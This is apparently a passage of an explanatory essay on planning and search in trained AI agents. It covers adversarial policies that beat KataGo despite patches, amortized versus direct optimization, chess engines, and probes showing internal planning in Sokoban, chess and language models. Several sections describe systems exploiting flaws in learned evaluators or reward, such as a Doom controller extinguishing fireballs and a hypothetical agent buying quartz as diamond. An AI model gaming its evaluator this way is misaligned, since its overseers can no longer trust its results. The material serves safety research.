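KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search explores the consequences. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained another program to beat it. This adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it because KataGo detects the danger too late.

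The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing with practically no search. It still won 973 of 1,000 when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. KataGo's developer then added positions like those the adversary exploited to its training. The same adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against an updated network playing without search, and none of 400 when that network searched 600 positions per move. But after further training, the adversary could beat the updated networks again.

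Later defenses were also vulnerable. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. KataGo's developer added examples of that attack to the training too, but another version then won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move. Across these tests, the adversaries won less often as KataGo searched more, so search helped KataGo overcome its evaluator's mistake but didn't reliably prevent losses.

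KataGo used its evaluator to choose moves, but maximizing the evaluator's output was not its objective. The adversary was trained specifically to beat KataGo. KataGo lost outright, the worst possible result in a game of Go, to a strategy that exploits a single weakness.

Turner's critics can point out that the flaw survived a huge number of training games and several attempts to repair it. A deliberate search found the flaw and kept finding new versions of it. If an evaluator this good has such flaws in a game with fixed rules, an evaluator for open-ended projects probably has more.

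Turner's side can point out that KataGo had searched thousands of positions for each move in ordinary play without losing this way. Exposing the flaw took a separate program trained specifically to beat KataGo. This fits Turner's distinction between using an evaluator and looking for its flaws.

Self-play probably explains part of this. When KataGo overrates a position and steers toward it in training, it loses the game, and training on the result corrects the evaluator. Errors that lead the search to bad positions therefore tend to disappear, while errors about positions that neither side seeks out can survive. An agent that carries out thousands of short projects could get a similar correction, but an agent planning one long, novel project would have to carry it out before learning that the evaluator had overrated it, which might be too late.

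## Policies that act without searching

An agent that doesn't score plans while deciding can't choose a plan because it scored that plan too highly. If such agents could solve new, long problems, designers would have much less reason to worry about search at decision time. Board games are a good test because researchers can have the same trained network play with and without search.

### Direct and amortized optimization

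In the 2022 essay *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguished two ways of getting a good answer. A *direct optimizer* computes which option scores best for each problem as it arrives. An *amortized optimizer* learns from a dataset of problems and their solutions, then maps each new problem straight to an answer. Collecting the dataset takes a lot of work, but each later answer takes little, so the initial work is spread over many uses.

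If s is the situation, W the world model and E the evaluator, the two methods look like this:

- direct: choose the action a for which E(W(s, a)) is largest
- amortized: choose the weights φ that bring f_φ(s_i) closest, on average, to the known solution a_i, then do whatever f_φ(s) outputs

Only the first method uses the evaluator. But the evaluator may have helped produce the solutions a_i, and its errors can reach the policy through those solutions.

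The two methods would give different answers even with unlimited computing power. The direct optimizer would find the option with the highest score, while the amortized one would only model its dataset perfectly. Millidge's example is a language model asked for a textbook from 2100 on how to align AI. No such book is in its training data, so a better model will only better imitate what people today would guess the book contains.

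Millidge reads shard theory, the account of values that Turner helped develop, as a description of amortized agents. These agents repeat and generalize behavior that earned reward in the past, without aiming at reward. He thinks powerful AI systems will probably combine both methods and be mostly amortized, though he is highly uncertain.

A reader of the essay applied the distinction to the two methods Gao and colleagues tested on language models. Best-of-n sampling is direct optimization, while reinforcement learning does the optimization in advance, so the model needs to generate only one answer.

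### How a search trains a policy

A search can find a strong move, but *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) notes that the search learns nothing that carries over to other positions. *Expert Iteration*, a method from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), addresses this by training a fast neural network, the apprentice, to imitate the moves of a slow tree search, the expert. The expert then uses the apprentice's guesses to decide where to look, which makes it stronger and gives the apprentice better moves to imitate.

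AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Google DeepMind (2017) described as its own teacher, runs on the same loop. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain how it chooses a move. Its network looks at the board, gives each move a prior probability P and estimates who will win. The program then runs 1,600 simulations. At each step, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

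Q + U, where U is proportional to P/(1 + N)

N is the number of earlier simulations that took the move, and Q is the average of the network's estimates for the positions those simulations reached after it. The search therefore starts with moves the network rates highly and shifts to others as the bonus U shrinks or if Q turns out to be low. After the search, the program picks a move, favoring those with the most visits.

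Training moves the network's move probabilities toward the search's visit counts, and its predictions of the winner toward the actual results. Suppose the network gives a move a 10% probability, but 60% of the search's visits go to that move. Training raises the 10% toward 60%, so the next search starts closer to the right answer. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

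The loop also produced new strategies. AlphaGo Zero came to play corner sequences that human players hadn't known more often than the ones they had. A network trained this way can later play such a sequence without searching, but by then the sequence is new only to people, because the network has already learned it in training.

### How much the search adds

These experiments measure players' strength in Elo ratings. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four. Ratings can be compared only if they come from the same group of opponents.

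A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Its network alone, playing its most probable move each turn, reached 3,055. Those ratings imply that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. But its rating was close to that of AlphaGo Fan (3,144), an earlier program that used search and had beaten the European champion. A good enough policy can therefore nearly match an older system that searches, and still play far better when it is given search too.

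For chess, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran two well-known programs with and without search:

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network scores each legal move | 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The search added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. With the search, AlphaZero took about 65 times as long to choose a move.

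Ruoss and colleagues mainly aimed to distill Stockfish, a leading chess engine that searches, into a network. They had Stockfish score about 15 billion moves from 10 million human games, then trained networks to predict the scores. Their largest network was rated 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs there.

The policy built on this network uses it to score every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. This counts as search over evaluated plans as defined here, with each plan only one move long, even though the network is often called "searchless". In smaller experiments, a version trained to predict the move Stockfish would choose solved 66% of puzzles, compared with 83% for the version that scores moves. Most of that gap seems to come from the move-predicting version having far fewer training examples.

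Leela's policy network is a cleaner example, because it outputs probabilities for all moves at once without estimating how each would turn out. It did about as well in the tournament as the largest distilled network. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a newer Leela policy, also playing without search, won all five games against a human rated above 2,100. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer to call such networks "master" strength, because the evidence for "grandmaster" comes from fast online games and nobody has tested the networks at slow time controls.

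The strongest chess programs still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. Better policies haven't made Leela's search redundant. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network design that added more than 100 points to Leela's strength when it searches, enough to win tournaments against Stockfish.

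Search had diminishing returns in an experiment reported in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026). A network rated 1,658 without search reached 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The first 10,000 searches added 1,456 points, and the other 90,000 added only 137.

The same experiment roughly tests whether search can replace what a network has learned. The researchers distilled the network into a much smaller one, which reached 2,697 with 10,000 searches and 2,873 with 100,000, still about 240 points below the large one. A small network can do more searches per second, so the gap might be narrower if both had equal time. Nobody seems to have a general rule for how to divide a fixed amount of computing between training and search, and a reply under Millidge's essay says there are no good models of this yet.

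### What happens on unfamiliar boards

Chess networks solve positions they have never seen. Nearly every game soon reaches a position that isn't in the training data, and only 1.33% of the starting positions in Ruoss and colleagues' puzzles were in it. Memorizing answers can't explain the networks' success on these positions. But the new positions come from ordinary chess games, so they resemble the training positions in many ways.

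In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network to predict Stockfish's best move. They excluded from the training data every position that can arise only after a pawn is promoted to another piece, such as one with three white queens. On puzzles with such positions, the network found the full solution 54.7% of the time, compared with 58.8% on ordinary puzzles. This is good evidence that an amortized policy can generalize to kinds of positions absent from its training data.

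Larger changes hurt the network more. In tournaments against versions of Stockfish weakened by noise in their search, it finished 115 points above the level-2 version in ordinary chess but 124 points below it in Chess960, where the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order. On artificial boards with up to 15 knights, its move was among Stockfish's ten best only 14% of the time, compared with 94% on ordinary test positions. It lost much less of its ability to follow the rules, and still made a legal move on those boards nine times in ten.

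The network came last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. The test was partly unfair because the network had no way to learn the new objective, while its opponents had Horde's rules built in. Even so, it won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White.

The network was about as strong in Chess960 as in ordinary chess against the people and programs that chose to play it on Lichess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on familiar patterns and openings, so shuffling the pieces hurts both sides, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in both games. But the network was only an average player, and a stronger network might adapt better.

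These tournaments compare the network with a different program, so they don't show how much search would have helped the network itself. KataGo's losses to its adversary are more direct evidence. Searching more reduced them but didn't end them.

Search should recover some of the loss because checkmate is the same in Chess960 as in ordinary chess, and a search that reaches checkmate doesn't have to rely on estimates. A search that stops earlier has to rely on an evaluator that may never have been trained on such a position. Search also helps only if the agent has the right goal. In Horde, White has no king, so Black would gain nothing by looking for checkmate.

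### How a policy inherits an evaluator's flaws

A student trained to copy a search's choices decides without the evaluator, but it may still repeat the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose a teacher runs the diamond workshop by scoring 1,000 candidate plans for each order, using the evaluator that scores quartz as if it were diamond. The designers run the teacher on 1,000 orders and train a student to choose the same plans. The teacher buys quartz in the 100 orders where a mineral dealer is nearby and makes diamonds in the other 900.

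The student learns to buy quartz when there is a dealer nearby. It computes no scores, but if 30% of its later orders have a dealer nearby, it will fail on those orders. The student can also make mistakes that the teacher would not. Suppose one dealer sells only clear glass. The teacher would ignore the glass because the evaluator would reject it as too soft, but the student may have learned something more like "buy clear stones from dealers" and buy it anyway.

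Suppose the evaluator has a second flaw: it counts every stone twice when there is a mirror behind the tray. The teacher's generator suggests a mirror in one plan per billion. The teacher scores a million plans during training, so it has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring one that uses a mirror. The student's training data therefore almost certainly contains no example. If the teacher handled a million more orders, it would score a billion more plans and have a 63% chance of finding the flaw. The student could handle the same orders without learning that mirrors raise the count. Even if it put up a mirror by accident, it would not become more likely to do so again unless designers trained it further.

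The teacher and student also need different repairs. If the designers add a density test that quartz fails, the teacher stops buying quartz on its next order, but the student keeps buying quartz until someone retrains it.

Ruoss and colleagues found a similar flaw, but it came from their labels rather than from a search exploiting its evaluator. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it outputs the number of moves to mate. They recorded all such positions as a 100% chance of winning, so their networks couldn't learn to prefer a quick mate to a slow one. In one game, their smallest network chose a mate in five over a mate in three. Because it has no memory of its earlier moves, it can keep switching between winning plans and sometimes draw or even lose. The researchers worked around this by having Stockfish choose the move in such positions, so the system again relies on search where the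 policy fails.

Millidge is fairly optimistic about amortized agents. If their training data make unsafe behavior improbable, a better model of the data should be safer, and the main risk is that the agent generalizes badly. One commenter objected that the unwanted solutions a direct optimizer would find may also get into the dataset, and that removing them could be as hard as keeping them out of a search. Designers can at least examine a dataset before any agent acts on it, but nobody can check 15 billion labels by hand, and checking them automatically requires another evaluator.

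### Whether training is a slow search

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher that searches, because the agent learns from the scores its own actions receive. A critic can reasonably call this a slow search, since training generates a huge number of candidates and keeps some as habits based on their scores. AlphaGo Zero also used an actual search during training, running about 1.6 trillion simulations in the first three days if its games averaged 200 moves. A network that answers in a few milliseconds gained its skill through that earlier selection.

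The critic is right that selection took place and that it can exploit errors in the training score. The Doom controller learned to extinguish fireballs this way. But this slow search is limited by what the agent happens to try. An action it never tries earns no score, so training can't make it more likely.

Miłosz and colleagues trained Leela's policy further through games against itself, with no search. This raised its accuracy on puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9%. Most of the gain came from near misses, since the winning move had already been the policy's second choice in 71% of the puzzles it failed. Training recovered no solution that the original policy had given a probability below about 5%. A search that scores every legal move would at least consider those solutions.

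Long plans make the limit worse. If a plan needs five unusual moves in a row and the policy chooses each one 5% of the time, it will complete the plan about once in 3.2 million attempts. Training can find the plan sooner if the early moves earn some reward on their own, but a novel project may give little sign of success until late.

Training can also improve the score without improving what designers care about. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a policy on puzzles alone, it made the study's largest gains on puzzles but lost roughly 260 rating points in full games. This didn't require the policy to search for a flaw in the scoring at decision time.

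It still matters whether selection happens during training or at decision time. Designers can test a trained policy before using it, and any bad habit they find won't change while they look for its cause. An agent that searches at decision time can produce a plan nobody has seen and act on it immediately. This difference shrinks if the agent with the trained policy keeps learning after deployment. It could also disappear if training produced a network that searches internally. That is possible, but goal-directed behavior alone doesn't show that it has happened.

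### How far the argument survives

Amortized policies show that a capable agent need not compare plans every time it acts. Leela's policy can beat a strong amateur at a game that rewards thinking ahead, even in positions it has never seen. The premise that something must select among candidates is then true only of the agent's history, as it was for the agent that solved its valve settings by elimination.

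But that history has to contain enough relevant practice. Millidge points out that a chess program using tree search needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, while an amortized one needs millions of games. An agent developing a new kind of press can't build enough presses to get that much practice. It could practice in a simulation, but it would learn the simulation's errors too. Otherwise it has to rely on skills from other projects, which may cover most of the work but not the part that makes the press new.

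Feedback can extend those skills. A commenter on Millidge's essay notes that practical systems adjust after each step instead of relying on a long plan made in advance. A policy that reacts sensibly to each failed test could therefore make substantial progress without comparing whole plans. It would get stuck where none of its trained responses worked. Search could then help if the system had a usable world model and evaluator.

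Millidge summarizes research in cognitive science as showing that people act mostly from habit when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and can plan deliberately when a task is hard and new. An AI system that worked this way would search far less often than a chess engine, but it would search on the problems least like its training, where a learned evaluator is also most likely to be wrong.

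## What planning looks like inside trained networks

A network that plays a game without a search program may still have learned to search internally. Researchers can't tell from its moves alone, so they have to look at its *activations*, the numbers it computes between its input and its output.

### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read some fact from a network's activations. Suppose a probe can tell in January, from the diamond agent's activations, that the agent will order a press in March. The agent may have planned the order, or it may just have read an email from the bank approving a loan for a press, and the probe inferred the order from that information. So researchers also train a probe on the raw input, in this case the email. If the probe on the activations does much better, the network itself has probably computed something about its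 future actions.

The network still may not use what a probe finds. An *intervention* tests this by changing the activations and checking whether the behavior changes to match. If researchers replace the pattern for "press" with the pattern for "gas reactor", and in March the agent orders a gas reactor, the pattern helps cause the order.

These tools can show that a network has a plan. It takes more to show that the network searches, since a memorized routine is also a plan. Four questions separate the two:

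- Does the network hold several candidates at once?
- Does it compute a score for each candidate?
- Does the score cover a whole plan or only a single step?
- Does the score decide which candidate the network follows?

### A network that pushes boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on levels with four boxes, without giving it a world model or a search procedure. It learned only from the rewards for its moves.

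The version that later researchers studied most has three layers and runs them three times before every move. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, so each square has 96 in all, and these carry over to the next move. At each update, a square's new numbers depend mainly on those of the squares around it.

This network solved 99% of levels it had never seen, while a network with built-in simulation of future moves solved 84%. On boards with seven boxes, its performance dropped by only 3.5%. Networks of this design also solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when Guez and colleagues made them wait for up to ten moves at the start, even though waiting gave them no new information about the board. Guez and colleagues took these results as signs of planning because they judged planning by an agent's abilities rather than its internal workings. But a large set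 of habits that takes a while to settle on a move might produce the same results.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside a network of the same design. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The simplest probes read only the 32 numbers that one layer kept for that square, yet did far better than probes on the raw board. When they drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

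They then built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. It normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random patterns. A similar test that redirected a box worked 56% to 81% of the time.

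In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on much harder levels. Their probe for box movements was right more than 90% of the time even 50 steps ahead. Changing what the probe read redirected the box as intended in 49% of cases. In many of the failures, the network seemed to resist changes that would push a box against a wall that the box later had to leave. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually replaced the worse plan they had imposed with a better one.

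### How a route grows, stops and disappears

Probes can show that a plan exists without explaining where it comes from. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used the network's weights to trace much of the process that produces the plan. They found that 59 of the 96 numbers at each square, which they call *path channels*, store the plan directly. For example, one is high wherever a box will later move down. When they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier moves, the solve rate dropped by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by about 10%.

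The network builds a route roughly like this:

1. It marks squares near each box and each target with possible directions of movement.
2. Sets of weights called *plan-extension kernels* copy each mark onto the next square in the same direction. Routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Weaker kernels turn corners, so a route tends to run straight until something blocks it.
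3. An obstacle puts a negative number at the end of a route. The kernels carry that number back along the route and erase the last few steps, which lets another direction emerge.
4. If two routes leave a box in different directions, each suppresses the other. The one with the higher number at that square survives.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the erasing step by making the negative numbers at walls positive. In one level, the network then planned a route straight through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change stopped routes from shrinking in 85% of cases in the path channels that store distant moves, and in 49% of cases in those that store imminent moves.

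To test the competition between routes, the researchers used a level where a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes were present at first, and the slightly stronger one removed the other within about two moves. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed. They also found path channels, extension kernels and this kind of competition in four other networks they had trained separately.

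### What extra time buys

A mark can move only about one square each time a layer runs, so the network needs several turns to finish marking a long route, which explains why waiting helps. Bush and colleagues found that the plan they decoded with probes grew steadily more accurate while the agent stood still. During training, the network began to benefit from waiting at about the same time as these plans became decodable.

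In the 2024 study, six steps of waiting raised the success rate by 4.7%. In most of the levels that this made solvable, the network had previously put its first box on a target about four steps too early and blocked the others. Waiting longer than 16 steps helped slightly less, and a long wait caused the network to fail at least one level that it otherwise solved.

The network also learned to take extra time to plan. Early in a level, it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step slightly reduced its reward. Its plan was worse than usual at the start of these circles, then improved about 60% faster per step than at other times. Making the network wait six steps before its first move eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues retrained it with the option to stand still for a small penalty, it did that instead of much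 of the circling.

They found no clear sign that the network represents whether it is circling. So the circling may be a habit that training rewarded because it left more time for planning. In this way, a system can have an amortized policy for when to plan and a separate process for making the plan.

They also trained a network with no memory, which has to build its whole plan in a single pass. It did almost as well as the network with memory on ordinary levels (98% solved versus 99%) but worse on medium-difficulty levels (59% versus 77%). This fits the view that harder problems need more computation at decision time, though the two networks differ in other ways.

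### Whether the Sokoban network searches

Results from the level with two equally good routes answer most of the four questions. The network represents both routes at once, each with a number at the box's square. Cutting the connections that compare these numbers stops the network from choosing between the routes, so the numbers are scores that determine which route it takes.

Each score applies to one direction at one square. Researchers have not found any part of the network that adds up the value of a complete solution and compares it with another. But the kernels carry information about targets and walls along each route, so the score beside the box partly reflects what lies many squares away. The candidates are partial plans, so the process counts as search over evaluated plans as defined here, on a small scale.

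The score can also be wrong. Each step reduces the reward, so a short route is better than a long one, but the path channels don't measure length. The network usually picks the short route only because it connects first. In a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares, Taufeeque and colleagues planted both in the network's memory, each missing two squares. The network chose the long one. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. The long route won because of a flaw in the scoring, which makes it a mild form of adversarial input, although researchers had to put it there.

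Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that this network is a *mesa-optimizer*, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that itself does optimization. The label seems fair if a pattern of local scores can count as an explicitly represented objective. The network's preference for short routes fits that description less well, because it comes from how fast marks spread and isn't represented as a score.

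This result helps Turner's critics, because training on reward produced something that functions as an evaluator even though nobody designed one. Turner's side can answer that the network scores only a few routes extended from boxes and targets, and not most of the strange plans in the plan space. The same kernels also extend the routes and carry the scores along them, so the generator and the evaluator are barely separate parts.

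The search also fails on winding levels larger than 15 by 15 squares, however long the network waits, because the marks fade before the route is complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain the marks by 1.2 let the network solve such levels up to 25 by 25. With a larger factor, it sometimes got stuck because it could no longer erase a wrong route. Training had tuned the search to the length of the training problems, which is some reason to doubt that a search learned on short tasks will work unchanged on long ones.

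### Future moves in a chess network

Leela's policy network plays strong chess in a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network represents future moves. They chose puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to judge without looking ahead.

Their main intervention was *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. Suppose the best line is to give up a rook, let the opponent capture it, and deliver checkmate on a certain square. Researchers run the network on this position and on a slightly altered one, then replace the first run's activations at a single square with those from the second. If replacing the activations at the checkmate square strongly changes the probability of giving up the rook now, the network is using information about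 a later move. Jenner and colleagues found unusually large effects at the squares where future moves in the best line would land. Together with their other tests, this is good evidence of look-ahead in many complicated positions.

But they studied one line at a time and didn't test whether the network compares lines. A strong player who recognizes a familiar checkmate pattern knows the next three moves without weighing alternatives, and the network could be doing something similar.

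Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work. He found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a lot between positions. He also reports evidence that it considers several sequences of moves, which supports the idea that it holds several candidate plans. His main findings concern which future moves the network represents, so they don't settle whether each sequence has a score, or whether any such score covers the whole sequence or just its next move.

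It is also uncertain how often the look-ahead decides the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the tests of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles, to see whether the look-ahead fails there or works normally but is overridden. It concludes that learned priors override the look-ahead. A network can therefore work out a good continuation and still play the move its priors favor. If so, making the look-ahead better or worse wouldn't always change how well the network plays.

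### Planned rhymes

A language model writes one token at a time, but it may still plan ahead. In the second line of a rhyming couplet, it could pick the rhyme first and write toward it, or it could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They looked for *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to particular words or ideas, and found that features for possible rhyme words were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. After a line ending in "grab it", the candidates included "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed one word's features at the line break and added another's, the model ended the line differently. The same change at other points in the text had no effect.

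This model holds more than one candidate ending, and the active features help determine how the line ends. But each candidate is a single word, so the model may write a line toward "rabbit" without ever having drafted one that ends in "habit". The strength of a word's features could be called its score, but it would score the word rather than the whole line. The experiment doesn't show that the model compares the two words by how good a line each would give.

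Later researchers have tightened the tests, partly because a probe may detect a rhyme that the model has not planned. If the first line ends in "fright", that sound is already in the text, and the probe may be reading it from the activations. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore uses two standards. A place in the network is compatible with planning if a probe can read the coming rhyme there much better than elsewhere. It is a causally active planning site only if replacing its activations with those from a run with a different rhyme substantially shifts the output toward that rhyme.

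Even then, the plan may affect only the last word. *What's the plan?* (2026) tests whether it also affects the earlier words in the line. The researchers change the planned rhyme, let the model write the second line, and then delete the first line and the last word of the second. They then ask the model to fill in the last word again. With the first line gone, only the remaining words of the second line can suggest the rhyme, so if the model still produces it, those words must have made that rhyme likely.

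*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) instead measures how soon a new line departs from the original after researchers strengthen the features of a different rhyme. The words before the rhyme changed more than they would from ordinary randomness in writing in models with 8 and 14 billion weights, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* counts something as planning only if a representation causes the model to write both the planned word and earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes the model write "an" instead of "a" before it. In couplets, models often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead unless researchers steered them toward a particular word. The evidence for hidden planning in language models therefore covers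 short stretches of text, not projects as long as a year of building presses. Models that write out their reasoning can also keep plans in the text itself, which these experiments don't cover.

### What the methods can miss

Probes can find things that a network doesn't use. *Searching for Search* discusses a probe that reads "king safety" from AlphaZero but might be tracking the number of pieces on the board, which tends to correlate with it. In the 2024 Sokoban study, a probe predicted the agent's own steps fairly well, but changing the activations it read altered the agent's action as intended only 7% of the time. This low rate was partly due to the probe. In a later, more lenient test by Taufeeque and colleagues, directly changing the path channels for the agent's steps redirected it in 53% of cases, compared with 21% using the probe.

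Probes can also miss an evaluator that is there. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a score attached to each plan in the Sokoban network and didn't find one. A probe on the whole board could read the network's total expected reward almost perfectly, but that was a single number, and probes on single squares showed no sign of separate values for rival plans. The time the network needed for a level also didn't match the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't search by scoring several plans and picking the best. A year later, an overlapping team found the competition between routes and argued that the path channels themselves resemble a score, which would mean the earlier probes had read the scores as part of the plan.

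An evaluator could be much harder to find in other networks than in the Sokoban network, which keeps a separate set of numbers for each square, so its plans are laid out like a map. *Searching for Search* points out that a learned search might not list moves. In chess, it might search over threats that any good plan has to deal with, in which case a probe for candidate moves would find nothing. The scores could also be spread over many activations in a form that a simple probe can't read. A failed probe shows only that the network doesn't store what the researchers were looking for in the format they expected.

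Interventions can also be hard to interpret, whether they fail or succeed. The facts a network represents depend on one another, so changing one can make it inconsistent with the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that some of their interventions failed for this reason, because they had changed only the current square and left the old plan on the others. A successful intervention shows that an activation affects the network's behavior, but not what the activation represents. An activation that makes a move more likely could be a score for the move's consequences or the strength of a habit.

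One way to tell these apart is to change a distant consequence and see whether the number at the start of the plan changes too. The Sokoban wall experiment comes close to this test, because a bad number at the end of a route weakens the steps leading to it. The chess and rhyme studies show that later moves and words influence earlier ones, but this could happen with a single plan and no comparison between plans.

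None of these experiments can show that search was necessary. Erasing the path channels cripples this network because it relies on them, but another network might solve the same levels differently. Bush and colleagues add that Sokoban's grid suits this network's design unusually well, so whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment remains open.

Designers who wrongly believe that an agent contains an evaluator may waste effort protecting it, while those who wrongly believe that it has none may give the agent problems far from its training without checking what it scores highly there. The Sokoban network has about 1.3 million weights, and a team that had already studied it closely still needed a second study to find its scores. A failed search for an evaluator in a much larger model is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

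## How subgoals, heuristics and habits reduce the search

The Sokoban network solves a level by extending a few routes at a time, without listing complete solutions. People don't list complete plans either, even for much larger projects. They pick a few subgoals, ignore most details and leave much of the rest to habit. If an agent can solve new problems this way, it may score so few candidates that the flaws in its evaluator rarely matter. Whether an agent can do this depends on where its subgoals come from and what scores the parts of its plan.

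### What splitting a problem saves

In the 12-step problem with ten options per step, an agent might know which situations it must reach after steps 3, 6 and 9. It can then plan each three-step stretch separately and score 4,000 sequences instead of 10^12. In general, splitting n steps with b options each into k equal parts reduces the number of sequences from b^n to k × b^(n/k).

| Parts | Steps in each part | Sequences to score |
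|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| 2 | 6 | 2,000,000 |
| 3 | 4 | 30,000 |
| 4 | 3 | 4,000 |
| 6 | 2 | 600 |

For the diamond agent, the three situations might be having a loan, having a press in the workshop, and having the press reach the right pressure. These are sensible places to divide the plan because how the agent completes one part has little effect on the next. For example, once the press is in the workshop, the rest of the plan hardly depends on which truck delivered it.

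Money does carry over, though. Suppose the agent has borrowed $100,000 and will later need $10,000 for a metal catalyst. If it scores presses without considering the catalyst, it may pick one that costs $95,000 and then be unable to afford the catalyst needed to run it. It could avoid this by treating "has a press and $5,000 left" and "has a press and $20,000 left" as different situations. But if it distinguishes 100 levels of remaining money, it has to plan up to 100 versions of every later part.

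### The cost of choosing the parts

The figure of 4,000 assumes that the agent already knows which situations to aim for. Suppose instead that it knows only that it will pass through one of 100 possible situations at each of the three points. It scores 1,000 sequences from the start, then 1,000 from each of the 100 situations at each point, keeping only the best way to reach each situation. That makes 301,000 sequences, which a computer scoring a million per second can still finish in under a second.

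This works because many different sequences lead to the same 100 situations. If every sequence led to a different situation, there would be 1,000 situations after three steps, a million after six and a billion after nine, and the agent would again have to score about 10^12 sequences. Splitting a problem therefore helps most when it has bottlenecks, such as a bridge that every route has to cross.

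Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, treat the choice of subgoals as a trade-off. Their example is someone who wants to walk from work to the post office and has rarely made that trip. It may be easier to head for a familiar café and plan the rest from there, even if this makes the walk slightly longer. They score each leg of a trip as

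−(steps in the route) − (time spent planning it)

The best set of subgoals is the one with the highest total, averaged over all the trips the person might make, and it depends on how the person plans. In simulations, a planner that explored systematically found the goal with less work if it first aimed for the midpoint of the route. A planner that wandered at random took longer with the same subgoal, because it was likely to reach the goal without passing through the midpoint.

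Correa and colleagues point out that finding the best subgoals by brute force takes more work than solving the task. This may still be worthwhile if the agent reuses the subgoals. If finding good subgoals takes as much work as planning 20 trips, and they then halve the work of planning each trip, the agent needs 40 trips to save as much work as it spent finding them. But the diamond agent will develop a new kind of press only once, so it won't save that much work unless parts of the project recur in other projects.

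The alternative is to pick subgoals by a rule that takes little computation. One candidate is to choose places with high *betweenness centrality*, a measure of how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places. Calculating it exactly requires finding all those routes first, but people can approximate it by remembering which places they often pass through. This approximation depends on experience of similar trips, so the rule becomes less useful as problems become more novel.

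### Searching with a simplified problem

In 2022, John Wentworth argued that many people who doubt that AI systems will learn to search have the wrong kind of search in mind. They imagine what he called "babble and prune", in which an agent generates many candidate solutions and discards the bad ones. He agrees that this is usually too inefficient. By *general-purpose search* he means any process that can take a problem from a broad class and return a plan that solves it. His account of how people do this goes roughly as follows:

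1. Relax the problem by ignoring most of its constraints.
2. Solve the easy version that remains.
3. Use that solution as a heuristic, a rough guide to where solutions of the full problem are likely to be, and bring the other constraints back.
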